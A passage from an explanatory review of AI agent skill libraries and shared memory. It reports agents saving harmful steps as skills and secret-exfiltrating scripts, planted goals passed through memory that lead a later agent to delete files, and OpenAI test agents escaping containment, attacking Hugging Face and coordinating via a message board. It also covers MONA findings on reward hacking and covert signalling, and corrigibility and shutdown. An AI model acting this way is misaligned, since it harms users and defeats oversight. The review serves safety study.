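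Wei and colleagues refined the planted texts until they looked like normal workplace material, so the rates apply to attacks by careful attackers. Newer models may also resist these attacks better.

Agents that look for tools online face a similar problem. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, 371 samples in all, and asked six models to turn them into tools. The model that refused most often did so 7.28% of the time. When the prompt asked it to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time. Much of the weakness therefore came from not checking safety unprompted, but even when asked to check, the model accepted nearly a third of the samples.

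Counts of malicious skills in public registries vary widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that collected 98,380 skills and confirmed from their behaviour that 157, about one in 600, were malicious. It also cites a Cisco report of more than 800 planted skills on ClawHub, roughly a fifth of the registry. That share implies a registry of only about 4,000 skills, so the report must describe an early stage of ClawHub. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, but the researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged, and they counted republished copies separately.

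Neither users nor scanners reliably filter these skills out. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub had 65,175 skills in June 2026, nearly twice as many as three months earlier, and that 77.86% of them had no stars and no comments. Three automatic scanners check the registry, and they disagreed on 38% of the skills that all three covered. Two annotators also labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. The best scanner caught 61.06% of the skills that the annotators thought needed review, and the worst caught 21.67%. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the rates may differ for the whole registry.

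### Harmful requests that turn into skills

A harmful skill can be written by the agent itself rather than by an outsider. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends the project's private settings to a team address, and to save this as the standard way of working. Much later, somebody asks for the standard scripts in a fresh copy of the project. The agent follows its saved skill and sends that person's private settings to the outside address without being asked. Without the saved skill, the same request is safe.

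To test this, Mao and colleagues start every task in a new container with a new conversation, so only the skill library carries over. They built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. In each sequence, three blocks of malicious tasks alternate with three blocks of related harmless tasks. Each block has three tasks, and the library updates after every block. The agent then does three more harmless tasks with the finished library. They ran Claude Code, Codex, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw with several methods of writing skills, for 21 combinations. Every agent used the model MiniMax-M2.7.

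All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the final tasks, and 15 caused harm there. Agents whose library never changed caused almost no harm. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the final tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Most of the harm therefore came from what the agents had learned during the malicious tasks, which could reach the final tasks only through the library.

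In two combinations that the researchers examined more closely, the first three malicious tasks raised harm in the final tasks from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%. Mixing harmless work into the same updates didn't remove the unsafe step, because the agent kept it while revising the useful parts around it.

Skill writing raised the share of harmless tasks that agents completed in 15 of the 21 combinations, but it also raised the share of malicious tasks they completed in 17. A developer who picked the method with the best results on ordinary tasks alone could easily pick one that stores harmful steps.

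Mao and colleagues then added two checks. When the agent writes a skill, one model marks unsafe passages and another may delete or narrow them but not add text. At retrieval, the harness ranks skills by usefulness minus estimated risk, and it retires skills that repeatedly appear in harmful runs. The table gives results for OpenClaw on the final tasks, averaged over two methods of writing skills. "Usefulness only" is the same system without safety information.

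| | Unsafe skill retrieved (%) | Harm (%) | Harmless tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 35.3 | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| Usefulness only | 30.7 | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| Safety checks | 8.7 | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| Safety checks that protect useful steps | 11.3 | 5.3 | 52.0 |

Ordinary maintenance for usefulness removed more than half of the harm and improved the agent's work. The safety checks halved the remaining harm, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks because the repairs sometimes removed steps it needed. The last version accepted a repair only if the skill still worked on a few harmless test tasks, and this recovered nearly all of the lost performance on harmless tasks.

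### The argument that goals spread through memory

In these experiments the harm began with a mistake or with someone else's bad intentions. Redwood Research's 2025 paper *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* described how the harm might begin with the agent itself. Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even if they have goals their developers didn't intend. "Memetic" describes ideas that spread by being copied from one mind to another.

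Suppose that an AI behaves well in nearly all situations but occasionally adopts a long-term goal of its own, and that many runs of this AI share a long-term memory. Only a run with such a goal has a reason to write notes that would change what later runs want, because it will end soon and later runs could carry on the work. The memory therefore collects notes in favour of long-term goals even if very few runs ever have them. Some later runs read the notes, adopt the goal and write more notes. A tendency too rare to show up in tests before release could therefore become common during use.

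A Redwood post gives the example of an AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does nothing significant about this, but occasionally writes a note that makes later runs care more about the issue. Over many rounds, this could become a goal strong enough for the AI to work against the developer. According to the post, this kind of spread could also happen without any run intending it.

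*Memory* here includes skill libraries, notes, shared code and conversations, and possibly future stores that people can't read. Skill libraries are among the easier kinds to inspect because they contain text and code. But later runs use skills as instructions to follow, so a goal written as a step in a procedure might have more influence than the same goal in a note.

The post calls the risk speculative and acknowledges there was no clear example of it at the time. A 2026 follow-up, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, describes it as the most plausible near-term way for an AI to become consistently hostile to its developers, though still quite unlikely with the models of the time. An AI that is already scheming when it leaves training has to hide this from nearly every test, but if the scheming starts only during real use, there is nothing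 for those tests to find. The post cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, as a case of an odd trait spreading during use, though through public posts rather than a designed memory.

### Is selection during use weaker than in training?

One objection to this argument is that reinforcement learning also varies behaviour and keeps some of the variations, far more intensively than a store of text notes does. Whatever makes long-term hostile goals easy for a model to stumble on during use would probably make them easy to stumble on in training too. A model that finishes training without such goals is therefore unlikely to develop them later. The weights also stay the same during use, and it is hard to find a text that turns a well-behaved model into a schemer.

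The objection also concerns how often selection can happen. Notes selected for helping over six months go through very few rounds of selection, while notes selected for helping on the next task go through many. Notes that spread quickly should therefore crowd out those that help only in the long run. On this view, developers should expect memories to spread sloppy work and ways of cheating on tests long before they spread plans for gaining power. The objection is weaker for a developer who works hard to prevent scheming in training and does nothing about it afterwards.

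Defenders of the argument reply that training and use differ in a way that matters to the model's reasoning. Almost nothing a model does in training affects the world after the episode ends, but in use its code and documents remain, and later runs of the same model work on the same project. If the model cares about the project during one run, it has an obvious reason to influence the later ones. Defenders also expect dangerous goals to come mainly from unusually ambitious tasks or from an AI reflecting on what it wants, rather than from selection among notes. If models' weights are later updated as they work, strong selection would also take place during use.

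Critics answer that the period over which selection rewards a note matters more than whether the work remains. They accept that long-term thinking comes more naturally during use, but they still think text notes are unlikely to turn today's models into schemers.

What spreads through a skill library depends largely on how the library selects skills. SAGE and its successors reward skills for helping with the next few tasks, and product libraries archive skills that nobody has used for a month. Both rules favour procedures with quick results, which fits the critics' prediction that shortcuts will spread first.

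### How retrieval alone can decide what survives

Li treats the admission check as a form of selection. Retrieval also selects skills if the harness deletes unused ones, and a small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how strongly.

Suppose two skills are equally useful whenever an agent uses them. One has a broad description, so the agent retrieves it in 60% of episodes. The other has a narrow description, and the agent retrieves it in 20%. After every five episodes, the harness deletes any skill that went unused in all five. If each retrieval is independent of the others, a skill that the agent retrieves with probability p survives n rounds with probability

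(1 − (1 − p)⁵)ⁿ

The chance of going unused for five episodes is 0.4⁵, about 1%, for the broad skill and 0.8⁵, about 33%, for the narrow one.

| Rounds of five episodes | Broad skill survives (%) | Narrow skill survives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 67 |
| 5 | 95 | 14 |
| 10 | 90 | 2 |

A library that starts with 100 broad skills and 100 narrow ones would have about 90 broad skills and 2 narrow ones left after 50 episodes. Half of the narrow skills would be gone within two rounds, while losing half of the broad ones would take about 67 rounds. A rule that deleted a skill after any five episodes in a row without use, instead of checking in fixed blocks, would remove both kinds sooner.

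The broad skills in this example persist because the agent retrieves them. They are no better than the others, and nobody planned for them to last. If a broad skill contains a harmful step, that step lasts as long as the skill does. The calculation also shows that a harmful skill can fail to spread if the agent doesn't retrieve it. In the experiments by Mao and colleagues, OpenClaw with a method called SkillOpt wrote very general unsafe skills, but the agent never retrieved them in the final tasks, and they did no harm there.

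Under such a rule, a skill serving a goal that rarely matters would usually go unused until the harness deleted it. The goal could still survive inside a skill that agents use for something else, or in a store that the harness loads in full every time.

### Tests with deliberately misaligned agents

In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested a memory that the harness loads at the start of every session. Current models don't generally have harmful long-term goals, so the researchers gave them one through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. In the first session, the agent has the goal but lacks the permission or the opportunity to act on it. In the second, which is connected to the first only by the memory, an agent with a neutral prompt gets an unrelated task and could carry out the harmful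 action.

In one of the 20 scenarios, the first agent believes that a folder of team notes is a security danger and should be deleted, but the folder isn't there and the agent can't delete files. It writes down its conclusion for later use. The second agent, whose task is to save changes to some code, reads what the first agent wrote, finds the folder and deletes the only copy of the team's operating instructions.

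Across 11 models, the second agent carried out the harmful action in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt named the goal. Some of these prompts also hinted that the goal should reach later sessions. When the prompt described only what the first agent cared about, with no goal and no instruction to pass anything on, the second agent did so in 18% of runs. Removing the goal from the first agent's prompt eliminated the effect. Some goals lasted through 100 sessions of unrelated work, and weaker models could pass them to stronger ones.

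Das and colleagues also tried to block the notes by having a language model review every memory, which cut the rate from 71% to 34% across 156 pairings of scenario and model. When the first agent had no memory tool, it wrote its goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions, and the harmful action followed in 11% of runs. A check on the official library therefore doesn't cover every place where an agent can leave instructions.

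These tests support one half of Redwood's argument, that an agent with a harmful goal often writes it down and a well-behaved agent often acts on it. They provide no evidence about how often an agent would develop such a goal without a prompt that supplies it, which is the half the critics doubt. They also leave out retrieval, the step where some harmful skills dropped out in the tests by Mao and colleagues.

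An idea can spread among agents even if it has nothing to do with their work. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes an experiment in which one of a group of Claude Haiku 4.5 coding agents was given a concern for the welfare of whales and instructions to spread it. The other agents took up the idea in their replies. The agents exchanged messages while they worked, so the case shows an idea spreading within a group, not through a library.

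### Agents that left notes for one another

An incident in July 2026 came closer to an observed case. OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests escaped their closed environment and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Das and colleagues, the agents had turned an internal store for software packages into a message board, where agents in separate test runs left notes that later ones read and built on. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a Redwood Research contractor investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites the investigation's figures of roughly 1,200 participants on the board, more than 70,000 messages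 and files, and about 700 agents in the attack.

*Interactive Alignment* (2026) treats the reports as strong evidence that information and goals passed between separate runs through old messages on the board. In one example, an early agent shared its findings along with a wrong interpretation of how the test was scored. In another, a later agent reasoned that it should use the board to recruit others and divide up the work. *Collective Loss of Control* is more cautious about how the agents first came to use the board, because that can't be inferred from many of them ending up there.

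The board was not a skill library. Nobody designed it as a memory, and it had no admission check or deletion rule. But it shows that agents can build a lasting store for themselves and that later runs will act on what they find there, which Redwood's 2025 post could only suppose. What spread also fits the critics' prediction fairly well. OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to a research model that used misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks. The agents therefore seem to have passed on ways of succeeding at their tests rather than a long-term plan of their own, though the consequences were serious.

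## Do the library and its episodes form one long-horizon agent?

The agents on the message board ran separately, but later ones continued work that earlier ones had started. Whether such a chain of short runs counts as one long-horizon agent depends on what the term requires. Three of the tests in this list come from the definition of a long-horizon agent, and the last comes from research on how to recognise an agent.

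- *Carry-over*: what the system does in later episodes depends on what happened in earlier ones.
- *Common goal*: one goal steers all the episodes.
- *Investment*: some episodes give up time, computation or success so that later ones do better.
- *Responsiveness*: the system would write different skills, or none, if the later consequences of writing them changed.

Any library that affects later work passes the carry-over test, so passing it is only weak evidence that the library and its episodes form one long-horizon agent. Responsiveness is the most informative test, because it distinguishes writing a skill to help later episodes from writing one out of habit, on a timer, or because the prompt asks for it.

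### Would the system write differently?

The responsiveness test comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, since it would stay the same size in a wider pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would pick another price if its customers reacted differently.

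Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse goes left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that goes right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and one that goes left finds it with probability 0.3. If somebody changes the cheese's probability of being on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. A mouse that keeps going right fails the test, even though going right was the best choice before the change. The mouse may learn of the change through repeated trials, so passing doesn't require it to think ahead.

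Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where one draws its boundary. A thermostat alone fails the test because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that a policy trained by reinforcement learning fails once its weights are fixed, although the training process passes.

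The same division applies to Voyager. Its harness saves every program that the critic approves and would keep doing so even if stored functions no longer helped, whereas the researchers would then have built something else. Almost any designed object passes the test if its designers count as part of it, so the test is informative only when applied to the running system alone.

Language models are easier to test than thermostats because they take text as input. An experimenter can add a line to the prompt saying that the harness will delete the library tonight, then check whether the model still puts effort into writing general functions.

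### Where an episode ends

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of episode. The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming stretch of time that people choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chatbot conversation. The *incentivised episode* is the span that training rewards or penalises. People often try to make the two match, but they can fail. If training runs from January to July, the incentivised episode could last up to six months, however short each session is.

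Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that can either take 1 point of reward for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If training treats each day separately, the agent learns to take the point. If it learns to give the 10 points instead, the incentivised episode is longer than a day.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had already tried this with very simple learners, whose entire policy was a single number. In each round, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows its reward.

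| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns a full point more in the next one. Always defecting averages −0.5 points per round, and always cooperating averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximise only the current round's reward, and ordinary learners almost always defected, as intended.

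The researchers then trained groups of learners in parallel and added an outer loop in which, at regular intervals, the worst fifth of the group copied the settings of the best fifth. With the same reward as before, many learners in large groups now cooperated. Another method, Q-learning, led to lasting cooperation in three of five runs without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action, and a learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the round before, so cooperation appears to raise the immediate reward.

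Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if acting on it would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learner would learn to act on it. The incentive to cooperate was already present, and a change in the training method revealed it.

For a skill library, the intuitive episode is usually one session. SAGE's incentivised episode covers two sessions. For most commercial models, outsiders can't tell how long the incentivised episode is, because that depends on whether training tasks shared files or other lasting traces. Carlsmith recommends examining the training process closely and running experiments to find out.

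A short incentivised episode doesn't guarantee that a model has only short-term goals. If training rewards gold coins collected within ten minutes, a model whose goal is to collect coins within ten minutes may score the same as one whose goal is to collect as many as possible over all time. If so, training doesn't directly select for the first over the second.

### What a skill costs

Suppose writing a skill takes d extra steps now and saves b steps in each later episode. An agent that counts the next H episodes expects to save bH steps in total, so it writes the skill if

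d < b · H

The table shows the choice for b = 6.

| Later episodes counted (H) | Steps saved (6H) | Writes a skill that costs 4 steps | Writes a skill that costs 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 | 6 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 18 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 24 | Yes | Yes |

The largest number of extra steps an agent will take to benefit later episodes therefore measures its horizon. If it will take 20 extra steps but not 25, it is counting four later episodes. The game that Krueger and colleagues used has the same structure, with d = 0.5 and b = 1, so a learner that counts even one later round should cooperate.

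At d = 0, a library can grow without any foresight. An agent with H = 0 neither gains nor loses by saving a skill, so it may save one anyway, and a harness that saves skills automatically grows the library whatever the agent's horizon. The number of skills an agent writes is therefore a poor measure of its horizon. Wang and colleagues found that the untrained model wrote more functions than the model trained with SAGE, but fewer of them were useful.

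If each later episode uses the skill only with probability q, the condition becomes d < q · b · H. An agent that spends at most 12 steps on a skill might be planning for two episodes in which it is sure to use the skill, or four in which it has an even chance of using it. The saving b can also be negative, as with the self-written skills that lowered scores in SkillsBench. A far-sighted agent would not write such a skill, so writing one would suggest that the agent had misjudged the skill or was following instructions.

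The agent that writes a skill may also not be the one that decided to write it. MUSE-Autoskill's skills needed about five reuses to make up for the work of writing them, but the researchers built the writing step into the procedure, so they were the ones looking five reuses ahead. The background reviews in Hermes Agent and OpenClaw similarly reflect how far ahead the developers were looking.

Training can also set the horizon. For chains of more than two tasks, SAGE gives the writer of a skill one bonus if at least one later task succeeds with it. The bonus is the same whether the skill helps one later task or nine, so lengthening the chain doesn't teach the agent to put proportionally more effort into a skill. SkillRise adds up later rewards but discounts them by a factor of 0.6 per task, so even an endless chain would count as only 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1.5 later tasks. If its reward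 counted steps, it would never favour spending more than 9 steps to save 6 on each later task.

### Reasons to count the system as one agent

Li treats the library as part of the agent's state, each update as a learning rule, and maintenance as a form of regularisation, which keeps a trained model from fitting its data too closely. On this view, an agent with fixed weights still learns, but the learner must be the library and its episodes together, because no single episode lasts long enough.

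This describes carry-over between episodes well but doesn't show that the system has a goal. A spam filter also updates itself as messages arrive, without planning for future mail. Still, a learning rule that keeps whatever raises success may make the system steadily better at something that no episode was trying to improve.

Kenton and colleagues give a clearer example of a whole with aims that its parts lack. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the *critic* predicts the reward for each action and the *actor* picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic aims only to predict accurately, and the actor aims only to follow the critic's advice. A diagram that treats the critic as the sole agent wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent correctly shows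 this incentive. A skill library could work similarly, with episodes that only solve the current task and an update rule that only keeps what worked.

But the method has trouble telling one agent from a team. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a person and a robot with the same goal, it merged all their decisions into a single agent, which they consider a mistake. A goal shared across episodes could therefore belong to one long-lived agent or to a series of short-lived ones that cooperate.

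A different argument comes from philosophy of mind. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down useful information in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so his belief about the address is partly in the notebook. Their argument depends on Otto always having the notebook with him, being able to consult it easily and trusting what it contains.

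Some skill libraries meet these conditions fairly well. The harness shows the agent its list of skills in every session, and agents often trust what they read. Two agents in SkillsBench, for example, used a script with the wrong units. But other agents in the same benchmark never opened their own skills. The link between a library and its owner is also looser than Otto's link to his notebook. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that one model scored 46.9% on a robot benchmark without a library, 42.4% with its own library and 60.6% with another model's.

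A more serious difference is that Otto already wants to go to the museum. His notebook extends the memory of a person whose wishes last from one day to the next. Only files and the model's weights persist between an AI agent's episodes. If training has left a lasting goal in the weights, the library could play the role of Otto's notebook. The argument can show that a library is part of an agent's memory, but it assumes that a lasting agent already exists.

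The experiments with outer loops suggest one way such an agent could arise without anyone planning it. Suppose a company compares two versions of an assistant on tasks that take 20 steps. Version A spends 4 extra steps per episode writing a skill, which saves 6 steps in the next episode only. Version B writes nothing. The table shows how many steps each version takes per episode once both are under way, depending on how the company handles the libraries.

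| How the company handles the libraries | Version A | Version B | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version keeps its own | 18 | 20 | A |
| The versions swap before every episode | 24 | 14 | B |
| Both versions share one | 18 | 14 | B |

If each version keeps its own library, the company picks A, even though it only looks at how quickly each episode finishes. Each episode of A would finish faster if it skipped writing a skill, but it benefits from the skill the previous episode left behind. The company therefore unintentionally selects for investment in later episodes, through the same correlation that caused the error in Q-learning.

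Swapping the libraries reverses the result because A's work now benefits its rival. Krueger and colleagues tested the corresponding remedy, *context swapping*, by rotating their learners through copies of the environment. It reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop in the simple tests, but it did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. Sharing one library also removes the writer's advantage, since the version that writes nothing gets the same skills.

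The evidence for this route comes from toy learners, and Carlsmith expects outer loops usually to be weaker than the direct pressure of training. A company might compare versions of an assistant a few times a year, while training adjusts the weights at every step. Selecting among versions could also produce only a habit of writing skills. The selected version might write just as many skills in a setting where nobody would ever use them, and so fail the responsiveness test.

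### Reasons to see only a growing manual

Manuals and software also accumulate changes, but people don't usually call them agents. For example, an airline may add a step to its maintenance handbook after an accident, and mechanics who never heard of the accident will then work differently. *When the World Is the Test Suite* compares maintaining a large skill library to maintaining a codebase.

The handbook meets the carry-over test, and writing it takes work now that helps later. It fails on responsiveness because it would not rewrite itself if the aircraft changed. The airline would rewrite it, though, and Kenton and colleagues use firms as one of their standard examples of an agent. By this comparison, a library alone is not an agent, but the library together with whatever maintains it might be. People maintain a curated library, whereas a model does much of that work in Hermes Agent or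 OpenClaw, so the comparison with a handbook fits those two systems less well.

Another objection is that the goals come from users and prompts. This is true of nearly every case so far, including Voyager, whose projects changed when Smyth and Suglia reworded its goal.

A system can still pursue a goal that somebody else set, as employees do. It matters more whether the goal would persist if people stopped supplying it. A chat assistant that gets a new request in each session has no goal that could persist. Voyager's harness inserts the same goal indefinitely, so the goal lasts until somebody stops the program or edits the text. A goal that starts in a prompt can also move into the store, as it did in the tests by Das and colleagues.

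A third objection is that designers can keep training short-sighted. Google DeepMind's *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, describes a way to do this without giving up foresight altogether. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if the rewards that follow it, including much later ones, are high. MONA counts only

reward for this step + approval for this step

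where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The agent learns to take steps that look sensible to the overseer, and has no training incentive to set up a situation whose payoff only the agent foresees. The researchers prove this for a simplified model of the two methods.

The MONA paper tests its method in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

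In another setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for some applicants, but with MONA it didn't. In the last setting, a small grid, an agent could block a camera and collect a reward twice, and it became more likely to do so as its optimisation horizon grew.

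If MONA were applied to a skill library, it would reward the writer based on a reviewer's opinion of a new skill, whereas SAGE rewards the writer based on what happens when a later task uses the skill. A writer trained with MONA might still accept large costs to benefit later episodes if the reviewer approved of them. In the cost model, the largest cost it accepted would then measure how far ahead the reviewer looks.

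The protection disappears if approval depends on real results. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial in which a second model, with fixed weights, made the decision from the first model's summary. The first model soon learned to pass nationality on to the second. CODESKILL uses this kind of feedback, training a skill writer by having a separate coding agent try out each skill. So using different models to write skills and solve tasks doesn't make the training short-sighted in MONA's sense.

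MONA also covers only training. A model could pursue such strategies for other reasons, as the MONA paper acknowledges, and a library continues to change after training ends. An admission check that runs each skill, or a rule that deletes unused ones, selects skills by their results. The calculation with broad and narrow skills showed how strongly a deletion rule can select even if no model plans ahead. The objection does refute the idea that a series of episodes automatically develops long-term strategies. Whether it does depends on whether later results affect what the system writes or keeps.

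### The four tests applied

The table applies the tests to the running systems and names the people or training processes that supply what a system lacks. "Not tested" means no experiment in the sources described so far answers the question.

| Case | Carry-over | Common goal | Investment | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Yes. Stored functions sped up its work in a new world. | Yes. The harness inserts the researchers' goal into every curriculum prompt. | Barely. GPT-4 only writes slightly more general code than the task needs. | No for saving, because the harness keeps every approved program. Not tested for what GPT-4 writes. |
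| Gemini team that killed the dragon | Yes. All four agents reused a helper function with a fix. | Yes. The researchers set it in one paragraph. | Yes. The agents wrote helper functions for reuse, as their instructions asked. | Not tested. The team did little after the dragon died, but that doesn't isolate skill writing. |
| LATM | Yes. GPT-3.5's answers depend on functions that GPT-4 wrote earlier. | No. Each question stands alone. | Yes, by the operator, who pays for a tool before it saves any money. | Not tested. Nobody told GPT-4 how many questions would follow. |
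| ASI and SkillWeaver | Yes. Agents completed more website tasks with the stored functions. | No. Each task has its own aim. | Yes. ASI repeats finished tasks as a check, and SkillWeaver practises in advance. | Not tested. The researchers fixed both procedures beforehand. |
| SAGE | Yes. With an empty library, the agent needed about four more steps per task. | No. Each task has its own instruction, although the reward links them. | Not tested. Extra steps don't lower the reward within the turn limit. | Yes for the training process, since a different reward for later success changed how much the agent reused skills. Not tested for the trained model. |
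| SkillOS and SkillRise | Yes. The skills are all that passes from one task to the next. | No. The tasks are related but separate. | Not tested. The model edits skills after a task, so editing can't lower that task's score. | Yes for the training process, since SkillOS produced a weaker curator when later tasks were unrelated. Not tested for the trained models. |
| Packages that people write | No. Sessions leave the files as they were. | No. Users bring their own requests. | Yes, by the people who write the skills. | No for the agent, which doesn't write. The human authors can adapt. |
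| Hermes Agent and OpenClaw | Yes. Later sessions can load skills that earlier ones saved. | No. Requests change from session to session. | Yes. Background reviews use computation for the benefit of later sessions. | No for the timing of reviews, which follows a count of turns. Not tested for their content. |
| Self-written skills in SkillsBench | Yes. The skills changed later results, mostly for the worse. | Yes, but only for two sessions that serve the same task. | Yes. The researchers require a separate writing session. | Not tested. The agent had to write skills in every case. |
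| ASPIRE | Yes. Success on unseen tasks rose as the library grew. | Partly. People supply the tasks, and the coordinator also tries to fill gaps in the library. | Yes. A fresh agent repeats the source task before a skill enters. | Not tested. Nobody varied what the coordinator expected to come later. |
| RATs | Yes. Practice improved results on tasks it had not practised. | Yes, during practice. One formula picks every task. | Yes. The team practises before it gets any outside task. | No for the choice of practice task, because the formula has no term for later use. |
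| AMP1+ | Yes. Each round of practice starts from the latest folder. | Yes. All practice episodes serve one task that people set. | Yes. The agent uses whole episodes for practice. | Not tested. The agent decides when to stop, but nobody varied how often it would face the task later. |
| SkillClaw | Probably. Scores rose, but partly because the system kept the best of several noisy tests. | No. Each user has separate tasks. | Yes, by the operator, who uses idle machines to compare skills at night. | Not tested. The nightly procedure stayed the same throughout. |
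| Harmful habits saved as skills | Yes. Unsafe steps from earlier tasks caused harm in later ones. | No. The later agent repeats a step without sharing the aim behind it. | Not tested. Nobody measured what the unsafe steps cost the agent. | Not tested. The experiments changed the earlier tasks and left the later consequences alone. |
| Agents with planted goals and a shared memory | Yes. Without the goal in the first agent's prompt, the later harm disappeared. | Often. The second agent acted on the first one's goal in 58% of runs. | Not tested. A note costs almost nothing to write. | Not tested. No experiment told the first agent that nobody would read its notes. |
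| The message board | Yes. Later runs built on older notes. | Partly. The runs had similar tests to pass. | Unclear. Agents took time to post, but the posts may also have helped them at once. | Not tested. The evidence comes from one incident. |
| Salesforce's ten-day research agent | Yes. A rule written after one failure changed how later workers behaved. | Yes. Files kept one person's goal through 47 resets. | Yes. The system turned a repeated failure into a permanent guard. | Not tested. There was only one run. |

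The Salesforce agent comes close to being a long-horizon agent without special training, although part of its persistence came from the person who checked in every day.

ASPIRE's coordinator comes closer to planning for the library itself. Lu and colleagues let it choose a next task that fills a gap in the library or tries an existing skill on something new. Once all tasks are finished, it can rerun those that scored badly because they came early, when the library was small. In RATs, described by Zhang and colleagues, a model can draft helper functions after every five practice rounds for abilities that recent failures showed to be missing. Both systems respond to gaps in their libraries, but neither experiment shows whether they would do less of this if fewer tasks lay ahead.

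An experimenter could use the cost model to test this. They could give an agent a recurring task for which a skill saves six steps each time, state how many more times the task will come up, and let the agent decide whether to write the skill, without prompting it to write for reuse. If the agent takes all later episodes into account, the most steps it will spend writing the skill should be below 6 when one repeat is coming, 24 when there are four and 60 when there are ten. It should spend none when there are no repeats. If its limit stays the same however many repeats are coming, the agent is following a habit.

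A second version of the test would change how often tasks come back over many episodes, with no announcements about the future. The system could then adapt only through its library and its rules for updating it, as the mouse adapts through repeated trials. It might pass this version even if each episode failed the version with announcements. In that case, the library and its episodes together would have a horizon that no single episode has.

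*AllocBench* suggests how the version with announcements might turn out. Its models rarely held back when the choice involved code, so most current models would probably write the skill too readily when few repeats were coming. We could then infer little about their horizon from how much they gave up to write it.

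## What stopping an agent leaves in its library

An operator can interrupt an agent that runs in short episodes at almost any time, but this leaves its library in place. "Stopping" the agent can therefore mean ending an episode, withdrawing the model, emptying or freezing the library, or removing other people's copies of it.

The sales agent wrote the skill `merge-branch-sales` after Lyon's accounting software began writing decimals with a comma. The skill has four written steps and a script. Suppose a sister company has copied the folder.

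| What the operator does | What happens to the skill | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the episode | The harness clears the context and leaves the folder alone. | Everything. The next run finds the skill in its list. |
| Withdraws the model | The folder stays where it is. | The script gives the same results as before. A new model reads the written steps and may follow them better or worse. |
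| Freezes the library | The agent can use the skill but not edit it. | The skill, until a branch changes its files again. Then a person has to repair it. |
| Empties the library | The harness deletes the office's folder. | The sister company's copy. The agent may also work out the method again from old transcripts or the branch files. |
| Removes other people's copies | Each holder has to delete the folder. | Nothing, if every holder does so. |

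Withdrawing the model does little to a library of code, since another agent can still use it. Voyager's functions helped AutoGPT solve tasks it had failed alone. Emptying the library may not change much either, since SAGE's agent could write its functions again and solved almost as many tasks. None of the four actions corrects a sales report that has already gone out with a wrong total.

### Agents that pass on their own off-switch

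In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it or switch it off. One of their conditions is that the agent creates new agents only if those agents are corrigible too.

They study an idealised agent that maximises a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a score. U_N scores normal work, and U_S scores how properly the agent shuts down once somebody presses a button. If the agent expects a higher score in one case than in the other, it has a reason to press the button itself or to keep people from pressing it. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a correction f that makes the two cases equal on average:

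U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f if somebody does

f = E[U_N if nobody presses] − E[U_S if somebody presses]

Their example is an agent that has to write control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The numbers in this table are invented.

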